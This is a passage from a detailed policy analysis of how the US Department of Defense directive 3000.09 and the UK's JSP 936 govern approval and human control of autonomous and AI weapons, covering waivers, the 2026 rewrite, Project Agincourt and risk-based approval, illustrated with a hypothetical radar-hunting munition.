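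The 2012 review lists covered failures that could lead to unintended engagements "or to loss of control of the system". The 2023 lists still refer to unintended engagements but, in a less noticed change, mention interference by unauthorised parties rather than loss of control. Elsewhere, the 2012 text sometimes added "to unauthorized parties" after the phrase about loss of control, so the drafters may have meant only hijacking, in which case little has changed. Read more broadly, the old wording also covered a munition that hits only valid targets but does not respond to an abort command. Reviewers using the current lists would have to address that munition under the items on human judgment or on procedures for switching functions off.

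### A clearer path or a firmer check

The revision can be read as making the path to approval clearer. Programmes now have an address for requests, a working group to advise them, a flow chart, and definitions of "formal development" and "fielding", terms the 2012 text left undefined. Horowitz said in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* that one aim was "to ensure a common understanding" of the directive inside and outside the Pentagon. The new process would be less discouraging to a service that had avoided autonomous weapons because it could not tell how to get them approved.

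The evidence equally supports reading it as a firmer check. The officials must now consider risks to non-targets, monitoring after fielding and how quickly software can be corrected, none of which the earlier lists mentioned. The 2012 lists also allowed a design that minimised the probability "or" the consequences of failures. The 2023 lists replace "or" with "and", so a programme can no longer excuse frequent errors by arguing that each does little damage.

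Both readings can be correct, because a clear procedure helps a good application and also makes it harder to claim ignorance of the rules. They differ over how many weapons officials will approve, and the text cannot settle that while "sufficient" and "acceptable" have no agreed values. The Pentagon's own account was more modest than either reading. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), a repost of the department's announcement, said the core of the directive was unchanged and attributed the update to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment.

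### The 2026 rewrite

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, gave the secretary of war until 3 September to update the directive. ("Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.) CSIS noted that the memorandum's annual reviews put the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. A weapon that takes several years to develop could therefore get approval for development under one version of the directive and need approval for fielding under another.

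The memorandum gives only general instructions for the new text, which must support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and be consistent with the memorandum's wider policy. That policy, as the White House set it out, includes eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and making AI "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The phrase "human judgment" does not appear. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A weapon could arguably meet that definition even if nobody could stop its mistaken strikes, as long as staff discovered them afterwards and fixed the software. The new text would weaken the standard if it replaced human judgment with controllability, but could strengthen it if it added controllability to the existing list.

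The memorandum followed a February dispute over autonomous weapons between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Just Security links the dispute to disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but it directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or prevent its use, without the government's knowledge and approval. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, highlights a further order to end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. The senior review does not examine suppliers' terms, so a company's refusal to let its model run an autonomous weapon is a separate restriction from the officials' decision. The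 memorandum's two orders may reduce a company's power to impose that restriction.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might trigger such an incident so that a host country would expel American forces. He asked six questions, with answers due by 26 June, about safeguards against both kinds of harm, enemy manipulation, briefings for allies and the staff assigned to civilian protection. He did not ask which existing review requirements would remain in place.

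Gallego had received no reply when he spoke to the news site NOTUS the following week. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such rule, although officers made similar claims in 2021. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should put human judgment into law. A Senate bill would do so for AI-planned attacks.

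The deadline passed without a new text. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting, said the rewrite was still under way and no new version had appeared by the end of September. The Pentagon had not published one by early December either, so there are no new requirements to compare with the old ones. It may have reissued the text without publishing it. In April 2026, the department approved its new targeting doctrine without disclosing it, two months before the Bloomberg story that NDTV carried.

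Other decisions show that the department wants quicker approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September. Under the memo, lawyers should complete their reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Approving officials will issue interim or conditional approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and finish the paperwork later. The memo does not amend the directive, and many counter-drone weapons would be exempt from senior review anyway as supervised defences. If the senior review took the same approach, units could use a weapon before the senior officials had seen everything on the fielding list.

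The Post's reporting from Geneva suggests something similar, though less clearly. American and Russian diplomats removed several provisions from a draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons in talks that ended on 4 September, according to three people familiar with the talks. One provision would have required people to check targets chosen by AI before a strike, and others called for "predictable" and "reliable" operation. The American directive has never required a person to check each target, so on that point the diplomats were defending existing policy. But the senior review already tests for reliability. A government may object to a commitment that could become a treaty obligation and still keep the same standard at home.

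The rewrite may also have to cover a new command. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Officials planned to consult Congress by the end of 2026 on giving the command powers to buy equipment, much as a military service does. Special Operations Command is the only combatant command that the 2023 directive lists among those who submit weapons for senior review. Unless a new version adds the Autonomous Warfare Command, a weapon the command developed itself would need approval, but the directive would not make anyone there responsible for requesting it.

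## Waivers for urgent military need

Paragraph 4.2 of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) lets the deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, waive both senior approvals for a weapon in cases of urgent military need. Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may request the waiver: the under secretaries for policy, for research and engineering, and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A combatant commander or service secretary who wants a waiver has to persuade one of them to request it.

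The waiver can cover all of Section 4, which contains the two lists of things to verify, and paragraph 1.2.c, which requires approval. The rest of the directive still applies, including the ordinary requirements on design, testing and training.

### The 2012 and 2023 wording

| Point | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "Urgent military operational need" | "Urgent military need" |
| Who may request it | Two under secretaries "and" the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Any of three under secretaries "or" the vice chairman |
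| Who grants it | Deputy secretary | Deputy secretary |
| What it can remove | The review requirements in section 1 of Enclosure 3 | The review requirements in Section 4 and the duty to obtain approval in paragraph 1.2.c |
| Legal review | Expressly excluded from the waiver | Not mentioned in the clause |
| Definition of the need | None | None |
| Time limit | None | None |
| Later review | None | None |

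The older clause lasted a decade. The Department of Defense amended *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) in May 2017 and described the changes as administrative.

The change from "and" to "or" matters most for control inside the Pentagon. The Department of Defense's 2012 sentence most naturally means that all three reviewing officials had to join the request, so a waiver needed the agreement of everyone whose approval it replaced. Since 2023, one official has been able to make the request alone. The senior review must be unanimous, so a single objection blocks a weapon, but an official who supports the weapon can now ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. The clause does not bar such a request after a refusal.

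The word "operational" also disappeared. The Department of Defense has a separate directive on commanders' urgent operational needs, *DoDD 5000.71* (2012). Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed it three months before he signed the first autonomy directive. Neither version of the autonomy directive lists it as a reference. A deputy secretary could use its procedures to judge a waiver request but does not have to.

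A weapon that receives a waiver still needs a legal review, even though the waiver provision does not exempt such reviews from being waived. A full waiver removes the items in Section 4 under which senior officials verify that lawyers have completed a review. But it does not affect paragraph 2.9.c, which requires the services to ensure legal reviews of any autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify. Other directives also support this duty. The general counsel's charter (Department of Defense, 2021) ties the review of a weapon's legality to the department's main acquisition directive. A waiver can still remove the preliminary review before formal development, and the assurance that someone outside the service has confirmed that the final review took place.

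The Department of Defense does not state whether a waiver counts as the "specific approval" that combatant commanders need before they use a weapon outside the exemptions. The department would presumably treat it as one, since commanders could not otherwise use the weapon.

### The example munition in the third week of a war

Suppose a service laboratory has flown the radar-hunting munition 100 times and it attacked civilian transmitters twice, but no senior official has reviewed it. In the third week of a war, a combatant commander asks for 200 of them. The directive routes such requests through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The vice chairman then requests a waiver of everything the clause covers, and the deputy secretary grants it.

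| Subject | Still required | Lost with the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | The service's legal review | The senior officials' check that lawyers have completed it |
| Reliability | Verification, validation and realistic trials | The officials' judgement of whether two errors in 100 flights are acceptable |
| Limits on the search | Enough confidence that the munition stays within its 10 km by 10 km box and 30 minutes | The officials' check of the design |
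| Civilian radars nearby | The legal review and the general duty to minimise failures | The specific requirement that design and planned use account for risks to non-targets |
| Software faults | Tests after changes, to confirm that safety features still work | Proof that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Operators | Certified training and an understandable interface | The officials' check that people can exercise appropriate judgment |
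| Use in combat | The commander's duty to use the munition lawfully and with care | An approval that fixes its missions, places and targets |

Two of these losses involve more than the officials' signatures. The requirement on risks to non-targets appears only in Section 4. So does the requirement to prove that a weapon without AI can be corrected quickly, because the general testing rules require rapid reprogramming only for systems with AI. If the department does not count the munition's signal-matching as AI, a full waiver removes that test.

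The waiver also affects when testing must be finished. The general rules say that weapons "will go through" rigorous testing but do not say when, whereas the senior officials must verify the test work before fielding. Other purchasing rules may set their own deadlines, but under this directive alone, a service with a waiver could deliver the munitions to the commander before finishing the full test programme that the directive still requires.

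A waiver is not an approval, which helps preserve control because a later version of the munition would still need the senior review or another waiver. But if nobody modifies the munition, the directive sets no deadline for reviewing the original 200.

### Whether the waiver is a loophole

The first argument for the waiver is that delay can lead to losses. Gregory Allen of CSIS called the senior review "incredibly rigorous", and a rigorous review of an unfamiliar weapon takes time. As an invented example, suppose enemy air defences shoot down one American aircraft every two days and the review takes six weeks. If the munition could prevent every loss, using it without waiting for the review would save 21 aircraft. At the error rate seen in the trials, 200 munitions would attack about four civilian radars, although the trial sample is so small that it is consistent with anything from fewer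 than one to 14. A deputy secretary could reasonably choose to send the munitions. Supporters can add that a named civilian official makes the decision and that testing and legal duties still apply.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the waiver a "loophole within this loophole". The group considered the senior review a loophole because officials could use it to approve lethal autonomous weapons that the policy otherwise ruled out, and the waiver let the deputy secretary remove many of the conditions for that approval. It also objected that the urgent need was undefined and so open to broad interpretation, and wrote that only the legal review would remain mandatory under a waiver.

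That last claim was correct about the list of review requirements, but it was too strong even in 2012, because the directive's general policy and a separate enclosure also required testing and the waiver covered neither. The objection that the need is undefined is harder to dismiss. A definition written in peacetime could exclude the emergency that actually comes, which is a fair reason to leave the need undefined. It doesn't justify leaving the waiver without an end date, though. The waiver could, for example, expire automatically after 90 days and require a full review before any renewal, since nobody would have to foresee the emergency to set that limit.

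In its assessment of the 2023 text, Human Rights Watch asked the department to limit its use of waivers. It also pointed out that autonomous weapons may target people if they pass the senior review, and that the department can waive that review. This is the group's best argument, because a weapon meant to select people as targets always needs the review, and a waiver is the only way to field it without the three officials' consent.

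Ordinary duties still apply after a waiver, but the service that wants the weapon largely judges for itself whether it has met them. The department's chief operational tester still evaluates weapons under that office's oversight, which does not cover every weapon. Avoiding delay is a weak reason for a waiver once testing is finished, because the directive sets no minimum length for a review, and three officials in the same building could read a finished test report in a day or two. A waiver saves weeks mainly when the evidence does not exist yet, which is also when reviewers are most likely to find a problem.

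### What is known about waivers granted

The public record does not show whether any deputy secretary has granted a waiver, refused one or received a request. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been "required to undergo" the senior review. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) noted that this meant that either no programme had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver. In January 2023 an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons.

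The official whom NDTV quoted in June 2026 also said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is true, the department had not yet used a waiver to field an AI weapon that chooses its own targets. The statement does not cover weapons still in development, for which the deputy secretary can waive the first approval, or autonomous weapons without AI, such as the example munition. Congress has asked for reports on waivers, but the directive does not require the department to announce them.

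### Faster approvals without a waiver

The department may seldom need the waiver, because it has other ways to move quickly. The clearest example is Hegseth's September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that he reissued it in November. Besides providing for interim approvals and ten-day legal reviews, the memo makes requests harder to refuse. According to ExecutiveGov, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If an official has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

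Services are also barred from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This avoids duplicate work but makes the first review more important, because any mistake in it carries over to the next service. The department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, also says that the memo does not authorise breaking the law or compromising public safety.

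The memo is stricter than the directive's waiver clause on one point. Its interim approvals depend on favourable tests and can carry an end date, while the waiver requires neither.

### Project Agincourt

A broader effort to move faster began on 30 September 2026, when Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare for the Autonomous Warfare Command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said that day, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* in The Straits Times. The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, report directly to him. West is on leave from his job as head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Strasiser is a Navy SEAL who has led the development of uncrewed systems.

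According to the legal news site National Law Review, the project is meant to try out a new way of buying weapons that brings operators, developers and manufacturers together and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Most of the money will probably stay with the military services. In a letter of 19 October reported by the government-technology site MeriTalk, West and Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut", and that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The letter gave no start date for operational testing.

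Combat can supply evidence that a test range cannot. In 2013 Human Rights Watch doubted that testers could recreate a realistic battlefield with an enemy who adapts, and in combat the enemy is real. However, errors in combat are harder to see than successes. A unit knows when an enemy radar goes silent, but it may never learn that one of its munitions hit a civilian transmitter 8 km away. A programme that expands weapons because they performed well in battle could therefore expand one whose errors nobody counted.

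The same organisations may also both use the weapons and judge them. National Law Review lists a joint task force for autonomous warfare as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. If Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a project memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained.

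### When a combat trial counts as fielding

None of this removes the need for the senior review, because the 2023 directive applies to every part of the department. It defines fielding as making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use, or placing it into such use, "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". A weapon therefore needs no second approval for an exercise or a competition on a test range. Unless it is exempt or has a waiver, it does need that approval before it is used to attack a real enemy or handed to a unit that may use it in combat, since handing it over makes it "available" before anyone fires it. Many of Agincourt's drones may be semi-autonomous, and those would not need the second approval.

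The better reading of the definition is that combat counts as operational use even when someone is collecting data. The definition contrasts operational use with testing but does not cover an event that is both, so a project office might argue that a combat trial is a test and falls outside the definition. If that argument were accepted, any service could avoid the second approval by calling its first attacks an experiment.

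A prototype that goes straight from experiments to combat may also skip the first approval, since it has never entered formal development. If it does well, the Department of Defense may start a full programme to produce thousands. But the department states that a weapon "covered by a previous approval for formal development or fielding" needs no further review, so the approval for the trial could arguably cover the whole programme. Senior officials might then never check the time and area limits and the risks to non-targets, as the development list requires. They could prevent this by approving a combat trial only for a stated place, period and number of weapons. The larger programme would then need its own review.

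## The UK's assurance rules for military AI

JSP 936 imposes duties throughout the life of every military AI system, and the level of risk determines who must approve each project. Britain has no equivalent of the American senior review, which consists of two decisions by named officials, both of which can be waived.

The UK Ministry of Defence marks compulsory duties with "must" and recommended ones with "should", but a team that cannot comply with a "must" may "tailor" the requirement if it assesses and manages the extra risk. The cover note describes the publication as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The ministry asks organisations that fall short to plan a route to compliance but sets no deadline for achieving it. An American waiver needs the deputy secretary's agreement, whereas a British team can tailor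 a requirement without approval from anyone so senior unless the added risk raises the project's rating.

### Whether the example munition counts as AI

JSP 936 covers the example munition only if it contains AI, whereas the US directive covers it either way. The UK Ministry of Defence loosely describes AI as machines doing work that normally takes human intelligence, especially if they learned to do it from data. It also distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones, which "only perform pre-programmed actions".

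One team could call the munition's signal-matching pre-programmed and conclude that JSP 936 does not apply. Another could conclude that it does, because the ministry's chart of AI techniques includes knowledge-based systems and because trained people also identify radars by their emissions. JSP 936 leaves such cases to judgement. A weapon that needs approval from three senior officials in Washington could therefore fall outside the British AI rules, although British lawyers would still have to review it under Article 36. If engineers replaced the munition's signal library with a classifier trained on recorded signals, JSP 936 would clearly apply.

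### The five principles

The ministry's five ethical principles come from its 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. JSP 936 turns each principle into duties for project teams.

*Human centricity* means identifying everyone the system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action, and assessing the good and bad effects on each group. For the munition, those people include its operators, enemy radar crews, and airline passengers whose flights depend on civilian radars. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes harmful effects from intended military ones, so destroying an enemy radar does not by itself count against the weapon. If a system has several modes or levels of autonomy, the team must assess all of them, even those crews rarely use.

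The *responsibility* principle bears most directly on human control. It calls for "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" throughout a system's life. For every agreed context of use, the team must set out where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable, and it must re-examine both if the context changes. The British rule is stronger than the American one on this point, because it requires the team to re-examine human control when an unchanged munition is moved from a desert to a crowded coast, a change that may not require a new senior review in the US.

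*Understanding* requires people to know enough about the system for their role. The ministry accepts that explaining an individual decision by a machine-learning system may be impossible, and relies on testing to show the overall level of risk. An operator might therefore know that the munition attacks a civilian transmitter on about one in 50 flights, but not whether it will do so on the current flight. Knowing the rate helps a commander decide whether to launch, but is of little use in deciding whether to abort.

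*Bias and harm mitigation* requires analysing data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias. Suppose that 90 percent of the recordings used to train and test the classifier came from military radars. A classifier that labelled every signal "military" would be right 90 percent of the time in tests, but a weapon relying on it would attack every civilian radar it detected.

*Reliability* covers correct operation, sensible responses to unexpected inputs, and security. The ministry does not expect AI to be reliable outside its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. Teams must therefore set geographical, temporal or functional limits on its behaviour. The munition's 10 km by 10 km box is a geographical limit, and its 30-minute limit is a temporal one.

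The ministry also suggests a threshold for AI that replaces an existing method. If the old performance targets are still acceptable, the new system may need only to be "Globally At Least Equivalent", meaning no worse overall. If aircrew doing the same job hit civilian transmitters in three strikes out of 100 (an invented figure), and the ministry accepted that rate, the munition's observed two in 100 would look good enough. Two assessors could apply this rule in the same way, provided someone has measured the human error rate and both samples are large enough. But an overall comparison can hide a change in who bears the errors, for example if the aircrew's mistakes were scattered and the munition's all fell on one type of airport radar.

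### Which requirements an assessor could check

The cover note to JSP 936 bases British policy on "the importance of meaningful human control". People exercise this control through "context-appropriate human involvement", the UK's phrase for control that varies with the system and its use. A footnote adds that such involvement must "always" be present throughout the AI lifecycle. JSP 936 defines neither phrase. An assessor could check whether a team has done the required work on control, but would often have to use their own judgment to decide whether the result is good enough.

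| Requirement | What an assessor could check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the people affected and assess the impact on them | The assessment includes civilians and covers every mode | Whether the benefits outweigh the harms |
| Set out where people are involved and who is accountable | Each agreed use has an entry and a named person | Whether the involvement amounts to meaningful control |
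| Analyse which tasks fall to people and which to AI | The analysis covers every mode and level of autonomy | Whether people remain "in control of" the effects |
| Determine what each group needs to understand | The team has listed the groups and their needs | Whether operators understand enough |
| Analyse data and models for unwanted bias | The analysis exists and covers the data used | Whether the remaining bias is tolerable |
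| Bound the system's behaviour | The limits exist and hold in tests | Whether they are tight enough |
| Set and demonstrate performance targets | The results meet the stated targets | Whether the targets and the confidence level are strict enough |

The third requirement comes closest to a test of control. It calls for evidence that there is no "accountability gap" and that people remain both accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. If jamming cuts the abort link after launch, the commander who launched the munition remains accountable for what it hits but can no longer influence it. An analysis that only named the commander would therefore satisfy half of the requirement.

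The UK Ministry of Defence declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because, in its view, compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. The ministry considers it "much more likely" that a concept could eventually be delivered responsibly than that it is intrinsically unacceptable. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), an academic paper, describes Britain's 2024 guidance as a stronger foundation than the US directive and credits it with "red-line prohibitions". If that guidance is JSP 936, the claim about prohibitions is wrong. The nearest thing to a red line in Part 1 is a rule that teams must not adopt AI where its unpredictability, or the difficulty of tracing its requirements, makes it too risky to assure. That rule could stop a particular munition, but it does not ban a type of weapon.

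The paper's broader comparison is fair about oversight during a system's life, because JSP 936 has more detailed rules on data, updates and monitoring. But the American directive is stricter about who must review a weapon. Unless an exemption or waiver applies, the same senior officials review every autonomous weapon, however safe its developers believe it to be.

### How the risk rating decides who approves

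A British team must assess a project's ethical risks at the outset and again when changes to its scope or outputs suggest a different level of risk. The team considers the likelihood and impact of harm together and gives each use of AI one of five ratings, which determines the level of approval it needs.

| Ethical risk rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers by exception |
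| Major | Defence-wide oversight, such as the joint committees on requirements and investment |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

The UK Ministry of Defence bases the rating on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains when safeguards are "in place and working as intended". This is a sensible way to judge a finished safety case, since nobody would operate the system without its safeguards, but it is a weaker way to choose the reviewer. Suppose the team rates the munition "severe" without its abort command and "moderate" with it. The lower rating assumes that the abort link will survive jamming, and it keeps the decision inside the organisation that wants the weapon. A senior reviewer who might question that assumption may therefore never see the file.

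The ministry lists AI in "kinetic effects", which includes physical attacks on targets, among the applications that merit special treatment, alongside novel and contentious ones. Teams must refer these to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's policy team, "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". That condition could apply to every special case or only to the other projects mentioned in the same sentence. If it applies to every special case, a weapon with a moderate risk rating might never reach the unit. Under either reading, the publication does not require every AI weapon to go to a minister.

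Outsiders cannot readily tell what separates a "major" risk from a "moderate" one. Part 1 leaves the framework for assessing risk to Part 2, which a 2025 listing described as not publicly available. It is unclear whether that has changed. *Supporting Resources*, a page on a military AI ethics website, lists Part 2 as the "Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit", and the ministry confirmed in October 2025 that it had developed such a toolkit. The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical hub, has published a separate guide, the AI Practitioner's Handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence for it.

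### The senior officers and their statements

Each of the ministry's main organisations, such as the Army and the Royal Navy, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). This officer makes sure that the organisation's AI projects have proper assurance and that someone manages the risks when ethics and military need conflict. The leader of a medium-risk or high-risk project must tell the RAISO about it. These two categories do not match the five ratings in the approval table, so a team with a "moderate" rating has to guess that it counts as medium.

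The UK Ministry of Defence also recommends an ethics manager and independent ethics assurance for large projects or those with significant ethical risk. The wording is "should", so a weapon team could decide against independent assurance without breaking a compulsory rule.

Every year, the executive board of each organisation must send the second permanent under secretary a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, supported by auditable evidence. The statement covers the organisation's AI as a whole, so a sound one from the Army would be some reason to trust its procedures but would not certify the munition.

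When the UK uses foreign AI or data, the RAISO must also be satisfied that it meets British policy. This duty matters more now because Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an agreement on 24 August that gives Britain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs and lets it train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*). If the munition's classifier learned from such data, its developers would need a record of where the recordings came from. They should also check that the recordings suit the place where Britain plans to use the weapon, because data collected near the front in Ukraine may include few of the ship radars found on a busy coast.

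### The example munition under JSP 936

If the Army wanted the munition, the file on it would contain at least the documents below. JSP 936 lets each organisation decide who does many of the jobs, so the middle column is partly an inference.

| Document or decision | Who is responsible | What could stop the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice and the Article 36 review | Government lawyers | A finding that its use would be unlawful |
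| Ethical risk assessment | Project team, then the approver for its rating | The approver refuses |
| Account of human involvement in each use | Project team and its governance chain | Nobody is accountable for a planned use |
| Division of tasks between people and AI | Project team | A mode leaves nobody in control of the effects |
| Operating conditions, hazard and security analyses, and test results | Engineers and testers, with risk owners judging the evidence | The munition misses its targets or is too hard to assure |
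| Transfer from development to the Army | The Army's RAISO | The officer does not accept the risk |
| Monitoring in service | The Army and its support team | The munition behaves outside acceptable limits |

Britain does not publish its legal reviews, so outsiders would not see the first of these documents.

The UK Ministry of Defence's rule in the last row is unusually direct. If an operational system goes outside acceptable bounds, including ethical ones, users must take it out of service until people at the appropriate level have reviewed it. Teams must also safely halt development or deployment when severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present. But one strike on a civilian transmitter would not necessarily trigger either rule. If the approver accepted a rate of two such errors in 100 flights, the first error is within the accepted bounds, and only a record of many flights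 could show that the true rate is higher.

When the munition is transferred to the Army, the receiving RAISO must "understand and accept" the risk of using it. However, RAISOs do not certify systems and are not responsible for assurance of individual ones, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a public summary of the officers' first reports. The Army's officer would therefore have to accept the risk based largely on other people's evidence. The wording lets the officer refuse, as in a second approval, but refusing would be awkward for someone whose job the ministry calls "strategic and facilitative".

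### How the rules work in practice

By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated a RAISO. They ranged from the armed services to Sheffield Forgemasters, a state-owned steel company. The Ministry of Defence said its implementation of responsible AI was at a "formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority said they were not yet using AI. In their statements, all the officers named a shortage of suitably qualified people as the most significant problem.

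The ministry also concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. This is a self-assessment, because the ministry's own organisations wrote the statements and the ministry summarised them. The public report does not give the number of risk assessments completed, the ratings projects received or the number of projects halted. The report is good evidence that the posts exist and that the organisations find them hard to support, but it is not good evidence that the process has changed or stopped a weapon.

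The ministry seeks some outside criticism. Its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, founded in 2021, has members from defence, universities, industry and civil society, including critics. By the time of the report, it had met ten times and had reviewed real cases as well as draft policy. The panel advises and challenges the ministry but does not approve particular systems.

Outside researchers have found similar weaknesses. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, by CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute and CSEP at Imperial College London, identifies a lack of in-house knowledge, staff and infrastructure as a critical barrier to AI assurance. Under the UK's rules, risk owners decide whether evidence is adequate, and an owner without expert help may have little choice but to accept the developer's account.

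In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published a study of the difficulties in applying JSP 936. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a partly machine-written digest, they carried out a structured interpretive review of the requirements in Part 1 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, evidence management, human-AI interaction, and ethics. They concluded that JSP 936 provides a foundation for governance but needs better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities. A review of requirements can show where a conscientious team would struggle, but not how often real teams do or whether they have found solutions.

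JSP 936 requires teams to check performance at "an appropriate rate", which for the munition might mean after every flight or once a year. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use as its surroundings change or adversaries adapt. It also finds that contracts do not yet set out concrete duties to monitor AI and assure it again after changes. If the munition's contract did not give the ministry access to the model and its training data, the Army might notice the classifier getting worse but be unable to correct it.

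JSP 936 requires any document produced with AI to state that fact, as its own foreword does. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported in November that the ministry does not track this use centrally and leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. Staff may still be labelling their documents correctly, but the ministry has no central record to check them against, which makes even this simple rule hard to police.

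### Whether Britain may let machines choose targets

In late May 2026, the Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that defence ministers were re-examining the principle that people should always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain also needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required".

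The story describes a debate, not a decision. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) likewise reported on 1 June that officials were "considering" lifting the requirement. According to the Greek news site in.gr, Carns also told the Financial Times that his view did not contradict official policy and that Britain would keep strict rules for autonomous weapons. He added that some British missile systems could already find and attack targets with limited human intervention.

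Carns's claim of consistency with current policy is more plausible than it first sounds. The 2022 policy requires context-appropriate human involvement in selecting and attacking targets, which may not mean that a person must choose each one. In his example, the commander chooses the area, the time and the class of target, and the munition selects the individual radar. Current policy already allows this if the commander's choices count as appropriate involvement; otherwise, Carns was proposing a change.

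The ministry's public statements do not resolve the question. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* quotes its position that Britain has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon" and notes its usual commitment to human involvement. Whether the munition is "fully" autonomous depends on whether the commander's choices count. The ministry does plan to include people at the point of decision in its Digital Targeting Web, a network meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, describes a hypothetical example in which human "deciders" at a headquarters confirm the threat after enemy drones get past a warship.

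The new government has since increased its ambitions for military AI. Cole and Wilkinson report that the Defence Investment Plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, and they call for safeguards that include mandatory testing and transparency about how the forces use AI. JSP 936 already makes testing compulsory, but it is internal policy that the ministry can change without an act of Parliament. The ministry has promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, with the first review due by November 2026.

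If ministers made human involvement optional, even in exceptional cases, they would have to amend more than the footnote that says "always", because JSP 936 would still require the team to set out where people are involved in each use and show that they remain in control of the effects. A narrower change would be to state that choosing an area, a period and a class of target can be enough to meet these duties. The duties would stay the same, but a team could meet them with much less human involvement in each attack.

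## The Political Declaration and NATO's principles

The Political Declaration and NATO's principles are promises between governments. Neither creates an official who can block a weapon's approval, so their effect depends on what each government does at home. The US directive and JSP 936, by contrast, are instructions from a ministry to its own staff, and officials in each ministry can refuse to approve a weapon.

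### Commitments, principles and standards

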